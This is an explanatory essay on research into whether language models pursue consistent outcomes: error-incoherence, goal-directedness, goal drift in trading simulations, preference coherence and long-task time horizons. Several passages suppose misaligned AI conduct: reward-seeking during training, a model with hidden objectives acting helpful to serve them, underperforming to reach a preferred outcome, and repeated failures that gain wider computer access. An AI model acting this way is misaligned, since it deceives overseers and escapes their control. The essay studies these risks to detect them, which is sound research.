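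Schmied and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models and say that frontier models need separate study. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) suggests that reasoning models have less of this problem. In a game where players combine elements to discover new ones, DeepSeek-R1 repeated fewer combinations than ordinary language models and came close to human performance, and o1 did better still.

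### Open problems solved and a training method missed

By late 2026, models had produced results that they could not simply have recalled, because nobody had published them. On 24 November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One was to find a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which means finding the best values for quantities under linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps such an algorithm takes grows no faster than a power of the problem's size and does not depend on how many digits the numbers have.

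A day earlier, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network with the smallest total edge weight. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes their statement that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified them.

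Epoch AI, a research group, found much weaker performance on other kinds of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it tested six models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

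A natural explanation is that mathematical results can be checked. Anyone who can reliably reject bad attempts can make a great many and keep the good ones. If a model has the right idea once in 10,000 attempts, 50,000 checked attempts will include it with a probability of over 99%. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Without a check, a model has no clear signal that it should go back and try something else, which fits Epoch AI's finding that models kept to their first attempts.

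But Epoch AI's October task was checkable too, since an experiment measures how much a training method helps. The difference may be the cost of each check. If an experiment costs $10, a $5,000 budget pays for 500 attempts, and an idea that comes up once in 10,000 attempts has only a 5% chance of appearing among them. So cheap, reliable checks would explain the contrast better than checkable goals alone.

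Checks also affect training, because developers can automatically reward a correct proof or a passed test. Models therefore get far more practice at revising their attempts in mathematics and programming than at deciding which research finding matters. To separate this effect from that of lacking a check during the task, researchers could give a model a fast, accurate scorer for one of Epoch AI's open-ended tasks. If its results improved greatly, the missing check would have been the main obstacle. If it still submitted its first attempt without revising it, it more likely hadn't learned to search in that kind of work.

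Part of the contrast may come from which results become public. Epoch AI chose its tasks in advance and reported the failures, whereas attempts at open problems usually make news only when they succeed. Differences between models cannot fully explain the contrast, because GPT-6.2 Astra, which generated the main ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm, also fell short of Epoch AI's standard.

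## Do models pursue a consistent outcome over long tasks?

A model that can search for an answer may still go off course before it finishes a long task. Over several hours of work, it has to make thousands of choices that serve the same result and notice when one of them was a mistake. When it fails, it may reach the same wrong result every time or go wrong in a different way on each attempt. A system that optimises the wrong outcome would tend to fail consistently, but so would a system with a simple misconception.

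### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is inconsistent. For repeated attempts at one question,

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual attempts and their own average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

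error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

Both sums run over all the questions. A score of 0 means that the model makes the same errors every time.

Suppose two models answer two true-or-false questions many times, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Model A always gets the first question right and the second wrong. Model B gets each question right half the time.

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
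|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Model B guesses at random, but only half of its error counts as variance because its average score of 0.5 is well below 1. For multiple-choice questions, the paper mainly uses a version of this measure based on the model's log probabilities, but squared errors gave similar results.

Neither pattern shows whether a model has an aim. Model A might be trying to give a wrong answer, or it might have learned a false fact. An effective optimiser can also behave inconsistently. For example, a good rock-paper-scissors player chooses moves at random.

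### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), questions about safety, and SWE-bench, in which a model fixes bugs in real software and automatic tests check the fixes.

When the researchers grouped questions by how long the models reasoned about them, error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. It also rose with the number of actions the models took on SWE-bench. On a safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example because the answers varied so much.

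Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although their accuracy was similar. One critic replied that the questions could still be responsible, because a short chain of plausible reasoning may lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while longer chains can lead to more, whichever model is reasoning.

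The researchers also varied the models' reasoning budgets. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. If reasoning for longer made errors less consistent, larger budgets should have increased error-incoherence. Perhaps some attempts run long because the model is already confused. There is therefore much stronger evidence that long attempts and inconsistent errors are correlated than that one causes the other.

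Averaging several attempts made errors more consistent. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. For Model B, averaging four attempts would reduce variance from 0.25 to 0.0625 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. An agent acting in the world often can't use this method, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

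### Are larger models more consistent?

Model size had mixed effects. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Larger Gemma 3 models also made less consistent errors on the hardest questions, but larger Llama 3 models did not.

The critique *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the paper emphasised its results selectively, since in most experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. Larger Gemma 3 models, for example, were more consistent in four of five groups of questions. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that in two of its three main comparisons, errors were less consistent in more intelligent systems.

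One of those two comparisons was a survey in which five people ranked 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The other comparison used very small networks trained on an artificial task. Neither measured repeated attempts by language models, so the result for them remains mixed.

Another objection in the critique is that error-incoherence ignores the size of the error. If a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, almost all of its error is variance, but it hardly ever makes a significant error. Its high incoherence would not reassure someone worried about a capable system with the wrong aim. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would also count as perfectly coherent.

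The true-or-false example shows how strong this effect can be. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence is *p*, or 0.99 for a model that is right 99% of the time. Across many questions, the score can still fall as a model improves if its remaining errors are on questions it always gets wrong.

Under the same formula, harder tasks do not necessarily produce less consistent errors, contrary to another objection. In this example, a question that is too hard for the model lowers the score if the model always gets it wrong. The formula therefore does not guarantee that the score rises with reasoning length.

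A member of the research team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and the team revised the paper to use "error-incoherence". The measure compares separate attempts, so it does not show whether a model is consistent within one attempt. If a model competently pursued a different wrong outcome each time, its errors would look inconsistent even though it was optimising for an outcome in every attempt.

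### Training networks to copy an optimiser

To study optimisation more directly, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function:

*f*(*x*) = ½ (*x* − *b*)ᵀ *A* (*x* − *b*)

Here *x* is a position described by four numbers, *b* is the lowest point of the bowl, and the matrix *A* sets how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. The bowl curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes it harder to descend efficiently. The program took 4,096 steps of equal length from each of 20,000 random starting positions.

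The transformers had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. They learned to predict the program's next step from its current position, writing the numbers digit by digit. This was imitation training, so they earned no reward for reaching the bottom. The researchers then let each transformer take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 new starting positions.

Suppose the lowest point is at 2 on a number line. A network that always finishes at 2.1 has a squared bias of 0.01 and no variance. A network that finishes at 1.9 half the time and at 2.1 the other half has no bias and a variance of 0.01. In the experiment, larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster with size. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to follow a long sequence of steps reliably.

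According to the critique, the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they had a different aim, and the experiment provides almost no evidence about misaligned superintelligence. One reader defended the experiment as evidence, though of uncertain strength, that models learn the right target before they become good general optimisers.

There are two further reasons for caution. The networks always wrote the most probable digit, so their variance came from different starting positions, whereas the language models' variance came from repeated attempts at the same problem. A network could also copy every step without representing the lowest point as a goal, because it only has to map positions to steps, much as a first-move table maps junctions to roads.

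### The argument that few systems are optimisers

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistent behaviour. A language model is a *dynamical system*, meaning that its state changes as it adds tokens. They argue that systems that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, meaning that the probability of picking one at random is zero, like the probability of picking exactly 0.5 from the numbers between 0 and 1. They conclude that AI systems will not act as optimisers unless developers put considerable effort into training them to do so.

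According to a Claude Opus 4.5 reply quoted in the critique, systems that write grammatical English also have measure zero, yet language models write it. Training does not pick systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein agrees, and says the point is that developers have to work hard for almost any useful property. On this reading, the argument gives no particular reason to expect optimisation to be harder to train than other useful properties.

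According to the critique, AI companies are also already making this effort, because they want systems that reliably solve hard problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein replies that the companies are training models to reduce total error, and that this puts no meaningful pressure on how the error divides into bias and variance. He expects better models to act more like optimisers of what they were trained to achieve. The paper is about what their remaining failures will look like.

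This reply correctly separates the amount of error from its make-up, but the two are connected. Suppose variance accounts for 0.9 of a total error of 1. Removing all the bias would reduce the error by only 10%, so a company that wants to halve the error has to reduce the variance. If long tasks fail mainly through inconsistency, training for success on them will push models to be more consistent, though most of the remaining error could still be variance.

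The findings also don't cover badly chosen rewards. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no serious mismatch between the training objective and what developers intended. They worry that where such a mismatch exists, it will cause most of the error as models become more capable. Reward-seeking, which increased during o3's training, could produce this kind of consistent error.

### Does a model use all its abilities to reach a goal?

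Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, took a more direct approach. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal:

goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R** − *R*₀)

*R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R** is the result the model could achieve by fully using its abilities. A weak model therefore scores 1 if it does as well as it can.

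In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. To estimate *R**, the researchers first tested how accurately the model could measure a single block when that was its only task. They then simulated an agent that measured every block this accurately and chose the two that seemed tallest.

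The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, so a random tower would average 15 cm. If a model could build towers averaging 17 cm but built towers averaging 16 cm, its goal-directedness would be (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still did much worse than it could have. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

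A low score is evidence that a model is not fully optimising the outcome it was asked for, but a high score is weaker evidence that it is, because a model with a stored habit of measuring every block ten times would also score well. The method also measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with taking many measurements.

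### Drifting away from a goal

A model that starts out pursuing its assigned goal may not keep pursuing it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated investment fund. In one version, they instructed the model to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, while giving it emails and news articles meant to push it towards profit.

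The researchers compared the share of its budget that the model invested in line with its goal, with and without this pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to reduce emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profit and pressed to reduce emissions. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

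Keeping to a goal under pressure is weak evidence of outcome optimisation, because a model can do it by repeating its earlier choices. In a harder version of the test, the model had to change its behaviour partway through, maximising profit for up to 64 rounds as a temporary step and then returning to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resumed buying low-emission shares in all 240 simulations. But after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, and under pressure to continue, it often failed to sell the high-emission shares it already held, with a drift score of 0.72. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds.

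To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking rounds with a single token repeated to the same length. Most models drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. Another test replaced the models' earlier responses with meaningless text. The more of these responses there were, the more the models tended to continue the pattern instead of returning to their goal. When the researchers deleted the earlier rounds but left the shares in place, drift no longer increased with the number of rounds.

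Arike and colleagues conclude that models drift from their goal mainly because they copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If this is right, a long record of past actions can trigger a stored tendency to repeat those actions, even after they stop serving the goal.

Newer models resist direct pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most of the leading models it tested kept to their goal in a similar trading simulation. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its behaviour. They may therefore have succeeded in the first test partly because they were continuing their own good behaviour.

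### Do preferences become more coherent with scale?

The goals discussed so far came from the prompt. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether models have stable preferences of their own. The researchers had models choose between outcomes in many scenarios, then checked whether the choices fit a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number. A consistent chooser always picks the outcome with the higher number. No such function fits a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers found that more capable models had more coherent preferences.

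This result and the findings of Hägele and colleagues can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because the two studies measured different things. A model can rank outcomes consistently when answering short questions and still make unpredictable mistakes on a long task.

Coherent answers could also come from cached behaviour. People's writing expresses fairly consistent views about which outcomes are better, so a model that imitates it well would rank outcomes consistently even if it never acted to bring any of them about. If a model's preference reverses when researchers rephrase or reorder the options, a utility function fitted to one version describes how the model responds to that version rather than a stable aim. Shen and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B's answers varied with the order of its examples, so researchers need to check for such reversals. A stronger test would be to give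 a model a task in which it could bring about an outcome it had said it preferred, but only by doing the task less well, and see whether it did so.

### What finishing a 27-hour task requires

Most of these studies tested models from 2024 and 2025, and models have since become much better at long tasks. METR measures this with a *time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as how long people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

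Suppose a model has the same chance *q* of avoiding a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work. To finish half of all tasks that take a human 27 hours, it needs *q*²⁷ = 0.5, so *q* must be about 97.5%. For each ten minutes' worth of work, the chance must be about 99.6%.

A model can finish a long task by making few mistakes or by correcting them. Correction matters because small errors add up. If each step adds an independent error with variance *v*, the total variance after 100 steps is 100*v*. If the model also removes half of the accumulated error at every step, the variance never exceeds about 1.33*v*. Hägele and colleagues also expect variance to build up unless something corrects it. Finishing long tasks is therefore good evidence of tracking, meaning that the model keeps returning to what the task requires after something goes wrong.

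The 27-hour figure refers to how long the work takes a person, not how long the model stays on course. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Estimates for long tasks can also be very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks.

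Models also struggle more when the goal is less clear. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and reports that performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful.

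Success on long tasks also doesn't show whether a model chooses its actions by comparing their consequences or by habit. If it habitually runs the tests after every code change and fixes whatever fails, the test results provide much of the information it needs to keep working towards the goal.

Finishing a task also doesn't show that a model has a goal beyond it. The instructions specify the result, and the next user can ask for something completely different. A model could pursue each assigned result for 27 hours and have no aim that lasts from one task to the next. But a model that does its tasks well could still have such an aim. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that a system with misaligned objectives may be helpful because helpfulness serves those objectives.

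Failed attempts could be more informative than success rates. A success rate of 50% could come from a model that always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others, or from one that completes each task half the time. Researchers could run the same long tasks many times and compare how the failed attempts end. If they ended in unrelated ways, the model probably lost track of the task. If failures on very different tasks kept producing the same result that nobody had asked for, such as wider access to a company's computers, researchers would have reason to suspect that the model had an aim beyond the task. They would then have to block its usual route to that result and check whether it switched to another.
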